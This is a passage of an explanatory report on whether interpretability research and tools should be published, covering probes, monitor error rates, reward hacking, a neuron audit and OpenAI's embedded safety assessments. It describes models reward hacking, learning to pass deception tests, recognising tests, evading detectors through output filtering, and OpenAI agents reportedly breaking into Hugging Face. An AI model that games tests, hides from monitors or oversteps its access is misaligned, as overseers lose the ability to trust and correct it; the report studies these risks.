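The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%, about the same as when the probes and insertions were added to the original model. Most of the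 benefit therefore depended on running the probes while the model answered questions.

This is the most direct example so far of one technique advancing both safety and capabilities. A model that makes fewer false claims is safer to rely on and easier to sell. A team that only wanted a more capable model could also use probes, which need little compute, as rewards for other skills that take a lot of work to check. However, the experiment covered only one behaviour in one mid-sized model.

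Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, expects much larger gains, including models that learn from less data because they can use detailed written feedback, and a "dramatically better return to scale". None of the cases described here shows a published interpretability result or tool making a leading model more capable overall. A laboratory that achieved this would have little reason to announce it, so the public record may understate the effect.

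### Training a model to pass its own safety tests

Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that if researchers release good tests for deception, developers may train their models on those tests. The models could then learn to pass without becoming honest, and deceive people in ways that the tests do not cover. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some tests in reserve. They also pointed out that future AI systems may be able to read public descriptions of how people check them.

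Goodfire acknowledges in its plan that if developers simply train a model to stop setting off a probe, the model can learn to hide the pattern the probe looks for and keep the bad behaviour. Goodfire tried to prevent this by having its reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the score. The company says that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probes could still detect false claims in the trained model.

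That is encouraging evidence about false claims, but it may not carry over to deception, where a capable model could have a reason to mislead whoever is checking it. Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and a different set for testing. A company can enforce that rule on itself, but once a detection method is public, any developer can train against it. Outsiders would then need to know which methods each developer had used in training before they could trust a good result.

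### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to judge whether publishing research helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same reasoning would work for AI.

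In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but unable to have discovered it themselves.

The same two questions apply to defenders, but how much they benefit also depends on whether a defence exists, how many people will work on it and how hard it is to put in place. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Criminals who fake a chief executive's voice over the phone exploit the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is much harder to change than software.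 Shevlane and Dafoe expected people to find some defence against many misuses of AI, but thought it would usually be more difficult than a software fix.

Because AI often imitates people in this way, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a result that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

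Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon release the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, nobody holds anything back, so researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Whether attackers could make the discovery themselves still matters. Chalnev independently developed a method close to the natural language autoencoder, which is evidence that skilled outsiders could have found the idea. On Shevlane and Dafoe's view, his willingness to publish it would not have been a reason for Anthropic to do so.

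#### Applying the framework to a paper

An interpretability paper mainly helps experts. The researchers who built H3 were in the Goldilocks zone for Anthropic's finding because they knew how to design an architecture and could benefit from someone else's explanation of what attention does. They were not attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the framework can also cover people who use research carelessly or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. Critics fear this behavior from companies racing to build stronger models.

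The largest laboratories may gain little from the paper, because they have their own interpretability teams and can study their own models. Smaller companies and university groups would gain more. A criminal with no training in machine learning would probably gain nothing from it directly, though a researcher might use it to build something the criminal can use.

The paper also gives defenders information they can't easily get elsewhere, including how often a method fails. If the paper describes a weakness in a hosted model such as Claude, the developer can fix it for every customer at once. If the weakness is in an open-weight model, the developer can release a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

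#### Applying the framework to a tool

Releasing a tool extends the Goldilocks zone to people with less skill or money. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code is most useful to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from a good paper, and that trained models matter most to people who can't afford the training. The same applies to trained components such as sparse autoencoders. Tools that let newcomers replicate a paper or trace a circuit in a browser also save work for newcomers with bad intentions.

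People have used methods for changing a model's internals to weaken the safeguards in open-weight models. The framework suggests that this is hard to defend against because the developer cannot change or recall copies people have already downloaded. Developers can also use the same methods to test their safeguards before releasing a model, and outside researchers can use them to find weak safeguards and warn the public.

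How much harm a new tool adds depends on what attackers could do without it. If they already have a method that works, a more convenient one mostly helps people who lack the skill to use the first. A company's earlier decision to publish the model's parameters matters more, because these tools can't change a model that the user can't access. A tool that works only on GPT-2 small, like OpenAI's demonstration of the Transformer Debugger, is of very little use to an attacker because the model can do so little.

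The host of an online tool can limit what people do with it. Goodfire, for example, filtered dangerous features out of Ember. The host loses this control once people can download the tool's components.

Detectors can also help people evade detection. The team that built Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for those articles. When the team used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against giving everyone a detector. An interpretability probe could be misused in the same way, since anyone who can run it can keep only the outputs it misses.

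### Which part of a release carries each risk

| Risk | Paper | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody designs a better architecture | Main source, since the idea is enough for experts | Adds little unless the code gives away an unpublished idea | H3 and Hyena drew on published findings, with no proven effect on leading models |
| Developers train and debug models faster | Explains the method and how well it works | Main source, especially with trained components | Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims, mostly by running probes as the model answered |
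| Developers train models to pass safety tests | Explains what the tests look for | Supplies a detector to train against | Goodfire reports that its probes kept working, in tests on false claims only |
| People weaken a model's safeguards | Helps those with the skill to apply the method | Main source, since it reduces the skill required | People have done this to open-weight models |

Withholding a paper makes the most sense when its finding is general, like an explanation of superposition, and outsiders can't work it out from the code. Withholding the paper does much less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to weaken a model's safeguards needs a working method and has little use for the evidence behind it. A laboratory worried about misuse would have to restrict the tool or its trained components, or withhold the model's parameters.

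The risk that models learn to pass their tests is the hardest to reduce by releasing only the paper or only the tool. Developers can still learn from the paper what to train against. If they have only the tool, they can train against it without knowing how often it was wrong before that training.

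## What outsiders cannot check without the paper

When people run an interpretability tool, they see what the method returns for one input. To judge whether the answer is right, they also need to know what the developers claim about the method, what the developers compared it with and how often it fails, which are normally reported in a paper. Anthropic reports in its paper on natural language autoencoders that the method sometimes invents details. Someone who has only used Neuronpedia's demonstration of the method could easily take a fluent explanation at face value.

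### What a paper adds to running code

A paper should first state what the tool is claimed to do. Suppose a laboratory releases a probe labelled "deception". Its developers may have tested whether it detects lies that the model tells, or only whether it detects text about lying. The label fits both, and the probe returns a number either way, so outsiders cannot tell from these which was tested.

A good paper also reports baselines, meaning the results of simpler or deliberately useless methods on the same test. One such check runs the method on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. If the explanations look just as convincing there, they are poor evidence of what the trained model learned. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of such checks among the pitfalls of interpretability experiments.

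They also list cherry-picking, and recommend testing on random or complete sets of examples and reporting the failures. Users of the software never see the failures the developers saw. If a method works on 30% of prompts (an invented figure) and a team tries 20, it will have about six good examples to put in a demonstration.

Software can also run on a model for which the method doesn't work. Circuit-tracer, for example, can draw a diagram for a model on which nobody has tested the method. A determined user could run those tests on an open-weight model, but that would amount to doing the research for the missing paper.

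### How many alarms are correct

Missing error rates are a particular problem when people use a tool to raise alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a model's activations during each session and flags 94% of the bad sessions, but also 8.7% of the safe ones. If 1% of sessions are bad, 10,000 sessions include 100 bad ones and 9,900 safe ones. The monitor flags 94 of the bad sessions and about 861 of the safe ones, so only about one in ten of its alarms is correct.

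In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, *s* the share of bad sessions caught and *f* the share of safe sessions flagged:

share of alarms that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Share of sessions that are bad | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 54.6% |
| 50% | 91.5% |

For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of sessions are bad, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to about 0.95% and still catch 94% of the bad sessions.

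A user who doesn't know the error rates can recover part of this information by hand. Reading 100 alarms would turn up about ten real ones. The missed sessions are much harder to find. Only six of the 9,045 sessions the monitor lets through are bad, so the user would have to read about 1,500 to find one.

Published error rates also let the user work backwards from the alarms to the number of bad sessions. If the monitor flags a share *q* of all sessions, the estimate is:

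*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 9.55% of sessions flagged, this calculation gives an estimate that 1% are bad. But if the false-alarm rate on this user's sessions is 8.0% rather than 8.7%, the same number of alarms means that 1.8% are bad. The user therefore needs to know what kind of sessions the developers used to measure the rates.

Goodfire's full paper, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), gives some of this context for a real set of probes. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. At those rates, more than nine in ten alarms from the imaginary monitor above would be correct. The share would be much lower for a company whose users' sessions are mostly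 harmless.

The 50% to 96% figure also depends on what Goodfire counts as hacking. Its examples include a model copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself, which someone with a stricter definition might not call hacking. Someone with only the probe would not know which behaviors Goodfire counted.

Goodfire also explains why it thinks the probes respond to cheating. Its researchers found a pattern by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples, then looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Goodfire also says the probes catch cases missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A buyer would want that baseline comparison before replacing one kind of monitor with the other.

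### Two studies that contradicted each other

A published paper can still be wrong or incomplete. Lan and colleagues open with a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism in a neural network. Both studies had passed peer review and seemed credible, but they used different experimental methods, so nobody could compare their conclusions directly. In 2025, Wu and colleagues fitted the two explanations into a common framework and found that each was partly correct.

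Lan and colleagues see this as a warning about relying on papers, but it is also a good reason to write them. The first two teams had each stated a claim and explained how they reached it, so a third team could work out where they diverged. If the first two had released only software, users might have noticed that the outputs differed without knowing what either team thought its output meant.

Lan and colleagues use activation patching, a common way to find circuits, to explain how small choices can change a result. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example "The capital of France is" and a corrupted version about Italy. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, *k*, with the one recorded from the original prompt. The component's score is the change in some measure *F* of the model's answer:

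Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted prompt with the original activation at *k*) − *F*(corrupted prompt)

A large score suggests that *k* helps to produce the answer "Paris". However, the researcher has to choose *F*. Two common choices are the gap between the raw scores of "Paris" and "Rome", and the probability of "Paris". With these invented scores, the two choices disagree:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
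|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 4 | 3 | −4 | 1.3% |
| With component A replaced | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 9.0% |
| With component B replaced | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4.2% |

Component B ranks above A on the first measure, because it closes the gap by 3 points and A closes it by 2, but A ranks higher on the second. An outsider can tell from the code which measure the developers used, but not whether they also tried the other one and got a different ranking. The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the result.

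To establish a circuit, researchers should check that each component is necessary, even if every component scores highly. Removing any one of them should make the proposed circuit match the model less well. Lan and colleagues cite work arguing that several circuits may match the same behaviour equally well, in which case even a careful experiment may not single out one explanation.

They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Much of this material is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. The community would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines, and a separate system would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. One of their precedents is MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum that researchers must report about microarray experiments, which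 measure the activity of many genes at once.

Their paper is a position paper, so it contains no evidence that the platform would work. They accept that the platform would need active users, and they warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. The proposal could help with a tool released without a paper, since users could pool their own measurements of how often the tool fails. It would help much less with findings about a closed model, because only people with access inside the laboratory can repeat them.

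### What a tool adds to a paper

Readers of a paper see the examples its authors chose, and a tool lets them try others. Many early findings about features looked weaker after people did this. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Teams that mapped the features of the same model also reported different results.

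Individual users can find such problems too. mvyleteljr (2026), a blogger who inserted artificial patterns into a model's activations, kept seeing a feature labelled "invasive species". mvyleteljr read the text that activated the feature and found mostly grammatical fragments and special characters, which an analysis by Claude had missed. The label was therefore weak evidence that the model had noticed the inserted patterns, which would have been a remarkable result.

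| What an outsider wants to know | Paper without the tool | Tool without the paper |
|---|---|---|
| What do the developers claim? | They state it | The outsider has to guess from labels and documentation |
| How often does the method fail? | They report it for their own tests | The outsider has to label examples by hand |
| Are the published examples typical? | The outsider has to trust the developers | The outsider can try new inputs, but may not know which results to compare them with |
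| Which experiments failed? | Candid authors report them | The outsider cannot tell |
| Does the code carry out the method as described? | The outsider has to trust the developers | The outsider can read the code, but has no full description to compare it with |

Outsiders need both parts of the release to answer the last question. They also need the tool to stay available, which a hosted service does not guarantee. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented a desktop interface that let readers inspect and change the features of Llama-3-8B. According to a notice added in February 2026, the interface has been deprecated.

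### The claim that most neurons have one job

Cammarata published his essay for Goodfire on 15 October 2026 and left much of the evidence to a companion paper. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B examined neuron poles. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions in which its activation can move. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

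Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts grew outwards from one idea, a process he calls recursive generalisation. According to passages thezvi quotes, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

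He also reinterpreted the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter because a vague enough description can fit any collection of images after the fact. A good description should also let people predict which new images will leave the neuron inactive, and anyone who can run the image model can test those predictions.

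#### Supporters and critics

Some of the strongest praise came from people at OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon wrote that the work might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. Dean W. Ball thought the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. His essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more cautious. It allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

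OpenAI may also have had a commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. There is no evidence that the talks influenced roon or Ball. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quotes, noticed that the excitement at OpenAI came from people outside interpretability, while specialists such as Leo Gao only thought the essay was fine.

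Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata had defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still seemed to him to have more than one. For example, Cammarata can count "do it yourself" as an offshoot of the "iy" neuron's one job, but a stricter judge could count it as a second job, and enough decisions like that would lower the 90% considerably.

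Nanda's other objection would apply even if the 90% were correct. People may understand part of what each neuron does and still miss what the neurons do together. He gave the deliberately odd example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world whenever it activates alongside a neuron for socks. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms, since 2% to 4% of every million poles is 20,000 to 40,000.

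#### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Several things changed between that figure and the 90%:

- **The model.** Qwen3-32B is much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.
- **The unit.** The earlier project counted neurons and the new audit counts poles. A neuron with one job in its positive direction and an unrelated job in its negative direction would count as two clean poles.
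- **The explainer.** GPT-4 wrote the explanations in 2023, and Cammarata now works alongside more capable AI tools.
- **The test.** OpenAI scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. The new figure is an estimate of how many poles have one main job, which is a different question.

The 2023 figure depended on the test used. It corresponds to about 5,200 neurons, roughly five times the number whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

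Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, which removes the difference between models. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance in choosing the neurons can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better explanations or a looser standard could explain it. To separate these effects, a researcher could score the new explanations with the 2023 method, then apply the new standard to the old explanations.

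#### What outsiders have to work with

IBTimes UK reported that the companion paper was still to come. Neither its article nor the one in Hindustan Times mentions any data or tool released from the audit. Outsiders can download Qwen3-32B and examine its neurons, but they can't check Cammarata's judgements without his list of audited poles and his label for each one. Neuronpedia lists a set of sparse autoencoders that Adam Karvonen released for the model in May 2026, five months before the essay, but they cover features rather than individual neurons. The site also does not let visitors run new text through the model.

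The claims about larger models are harder to check. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Goodfire had to build special infrastructure to use standard interpretability methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters. Few outside groups could do the same, so most people will depend on the companion paper for these claims.

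To settle the dispute over definitions, the paper would need to define what counts as one job and report how often two people judging the same pole agree. It would also need to test the labels on text that wasn't used to write them, and report how many poles in an untrained network pass the same audit. Goodfire could release the labels for Qwen3-32B before any of that is ready, and outsiders with enough hardware could immediately start checking them for mistakes.

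## Who decides what is released, and to whom

Goodfire can choose when to release Cammarata's labels and who sees them first. It could put them online for everyone, or ask a few outside specialists to check them under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the disputes in this section are about who sees findings first, and whether the company that owns them should decide that.

### Choosing an audience for each result

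Hobbhahn and Chan proposed differential publishing in their 2023 post. It means choosing the audience for each result by how much it helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. A researcher would work through it roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much the result helps people make AI safer, and how easily someone could use it to make AI more capable.
2. If it has little potential for capabilities, publish it widely.
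3. If it has a lot, show it at first to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

A circuit in GPT-2 small would go straight to the public. A full explanation of superposition, which Hobbhahn and Chan thought might make training much cheaper, would go to the small circle first. Because this restriction is only initial, somebody also has to decide later whether to widen the audience.

The weak point is the researcher's estimate of what an insight could do for capabilities. One commenter on the proposal expected that researchers would often learn this only years after publishing, once the rest of the field had worked out the uses. Trusted readers can help if they know more about model design than the researcher does. But many people with that knowledge work for companies that build models, so the researcher may end up giving the insight to people who could use it.

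The discussion also considered a hard case, a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in plain terms. One researcher replied that publication is valuable mainly because it speeds up further interpretability research, and little of that research would remain to be done once such a tool existed. If so, the argument for openness weakens as interpretability research advances.

Nobody outside can count how often researchers have followed the proposal, since a result that stays in a trusted circle leaves no public trace.

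#### Conjecture's private default

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment, planned from the start to keep its research private by default and to seek outside advice before publishing. Its internal policy, which it made public in July 2022, sorted information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a fixed group; and public, for everyone. A plan like this needs advisers who understand a finding and gain nothing from its release, and staff who keep to the limits after they leave.

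In December 2022, three Conjecture researchers posted what is probably the company's most influential interpretability result, an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. Conjecture's policy allowed publication after review, so the release did not break it. Within two years, Anthropic and OpenAI were training autoencoders on their flagship models. A reviewer in 2022 would have had to guess that the method would become the field's standard tool and then lose to simpler methods in some tests. Conjecture turned to a different research programme in 2023, so there was little time to see how well its policy worked for interpretability.

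#### Soares's closed community

Soares's private network depends on members keeping their promise not to advance capabilities. They therefore need to agree on what counts as a capability use, which is hard when the same finding can make a model both more honest and easier to sell. They also need a way to detect breaches, because a member who works at a large laboratory can use an idea there without telling anyone where it came from.

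Size is another problem. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each member has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* members:

| Members | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 77.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 99.8% |

A group of 10 might keep a secret for a while, but it would exclude most of the people who improve a tool by using it. Expanding the group to 200 would bring in more of those improvements, but the secret would almost certainly leak within a few years.

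One reader of Soares's post suggested stronger protection through non-disclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that this would slow the work. Another worried that if cautious researchers stop publishing, the people who worry least about the risks will continue, and their approach will shape the field. An academic in the debate over Hobbhahn and Chan's post said that university researchers have to publish something, and that he would rather they published interpretability than capabilities work.

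Nobody has publicly announced a community on Soares's terms, though the members of a working one might prefer to keep it private. His own institute, MIRI, offers a partial precedent. In 2018 it said it would keep its new research private by default, and at the end of 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. The research was not mainly on interpretability, and secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. But other researchers could learn little from the failure because they had never seen most of what MIRI tried.

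### OpenAI's embedded assessments

A laboratory can also invite a few outside experts to work inside the company with deep access to its models. This arrangement, called an embedded assessment, lets them study things the company would never put online.

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Ten days after the pledge, the company published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, which included allowing time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

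OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and several AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors can receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

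#### What the four assessors can see

Hobbhahn now runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people who control them. Apollo is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert its controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

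Apollo's researchers can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints and read the results of training runs, including the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad.

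METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. In a footnote that thezvi quotes, OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

Transluce, another non-profit, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

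Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the most relevant to interpretability. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to study OpenAI's models during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that they will analyse the models' internal computation to monitor known risks and unusual behaviour, hoping to catch problems that ordinary monitoring misses. This lets a few outsiders study the inside of a closed flagship model, but OpenAI keeps the model and most of the findings. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns.

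#### Who may publish what, and when

OpenAI's earlier rules for outside testers were tighter. In questionnaire answers recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said evaluators could publish freely about a model already on the market if they had tested it independently. Results from testing before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its own safety reports.

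In a pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

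The November agreements improve on this mainly by letting assessors talk about the limits on their work.

| Assessment | What the assessors may publish | What OpenAI may ask to remove or keep private | Can assessors explain the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July to August 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | They could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research, announced November 2026 | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how redactions affect the conclusions |
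| Transluce, announced November 2026 | A final report on released models only | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The right to explain limits is worth having because a reader who knows that OpenAI removed the evidence for a claim can trust the claim less. But the reader still cannot check the claim, just as someone without access to Claude cannot check a paper about it.

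The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models could matter more than redaction. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so an early warning would be most useful for those models. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one of them, it can't tell the public, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

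Apollo also can't publish something an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. To take an invented example, if an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, perhaps the monitor's own records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a chance to keep an embarrassing fact out of the report if the records that would establish it are outside the agreed scope.

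OpenAI's protocols provide for a responsible disclosure period before publication, similar to the time software vendors get to fix a flaw. Transluce has to send OpenAI its report before release, and the terms it has published don't specify how many days OpenAI has to review it. Transluce's six weeks on site would end around the middle of January 2027, so the public report should come after that.

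Not every finding needs this kind of delay. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is one that people could soon exploit to do real harm and that has a specific, feasible fix. Advance notice makes sense there because the developer can fix the problem before it becomes public. Most interpretability findings would probably count as behavioural flaws. If an assessor found that a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quick patch could not fix that, and a long delay would do little to protect users.

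#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent. Its members are outside the team that would have to justify a refusal, but the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company and would also lose money if a report damaged the business. Transluce's description of the process doesn't mention an outside arbitrator.

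OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually stop someone from moving straight from one employer to a competitor. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which would explain why OpenAI wanted cool-off periods. OpenAI also reviews each member of Transluce's embedded team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

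An assessor can also have reasons to judge a company leniently. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. IT之家, citing The Information, says an OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. OpenAI could therefore become a long-term customer. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which could bias Goodfire against OpenAI. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may be good for OpenAI's models but a poor basis for an independent verdict on them.

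#### Whether the access is deep enough

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

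OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each, which makes their results hard to compare. If Apollo finds a problem and Transluce doesn't, the reason may be that they had different access.

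Transluce itself provides the best evidence on the pledge, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi points to another gap, that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the four groups are good choices and the work is worth doing, as long as OpenAI treats it as a first step.

By early December, access had already become an issue. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The article is brief and comes from a minor outlet. Apollo's own reports will be much better evidence, and should show whether the right to explain limits has any practical effect.

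### Decisions inside a laboratory

An embedded assessor sees what the laboratory agrees to show. The laboratory decides everything else alone. The people who judge a release work for the laboratory, which bears the commercial cost, while outsiders get much of the benefit.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing over time, while sharing safety research becomes more important. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities work because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Under both policies, someone inside the company must decide which category a finding belongs to. The right category is often unclear for interpretability research, and a manager who wants to keep a finding from competitors can usually find a safety argument for doing so. Google DeepMind has stricter review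 rules, but it also makes these decisions internally.

In the 2023 debate on publishing, researchers disagreed about how strongly a company's interests affect its interpretability team. One thought the team at a company like Anthropic would feel pressure to help the rest of the company build better models, partly because colleagues get most excited about work that does. Another thought such teams choose their research almost freely, and that the company influences them mainly through hiring and culture. Neither offered evidence from inside a team. Both views lead to similar advice for an outsider, since a team that chooses its research freely may still need approval to publish it.

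#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees from its safety department, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newsletter Understanding AI collected their accounts. thezvi describes all three as closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

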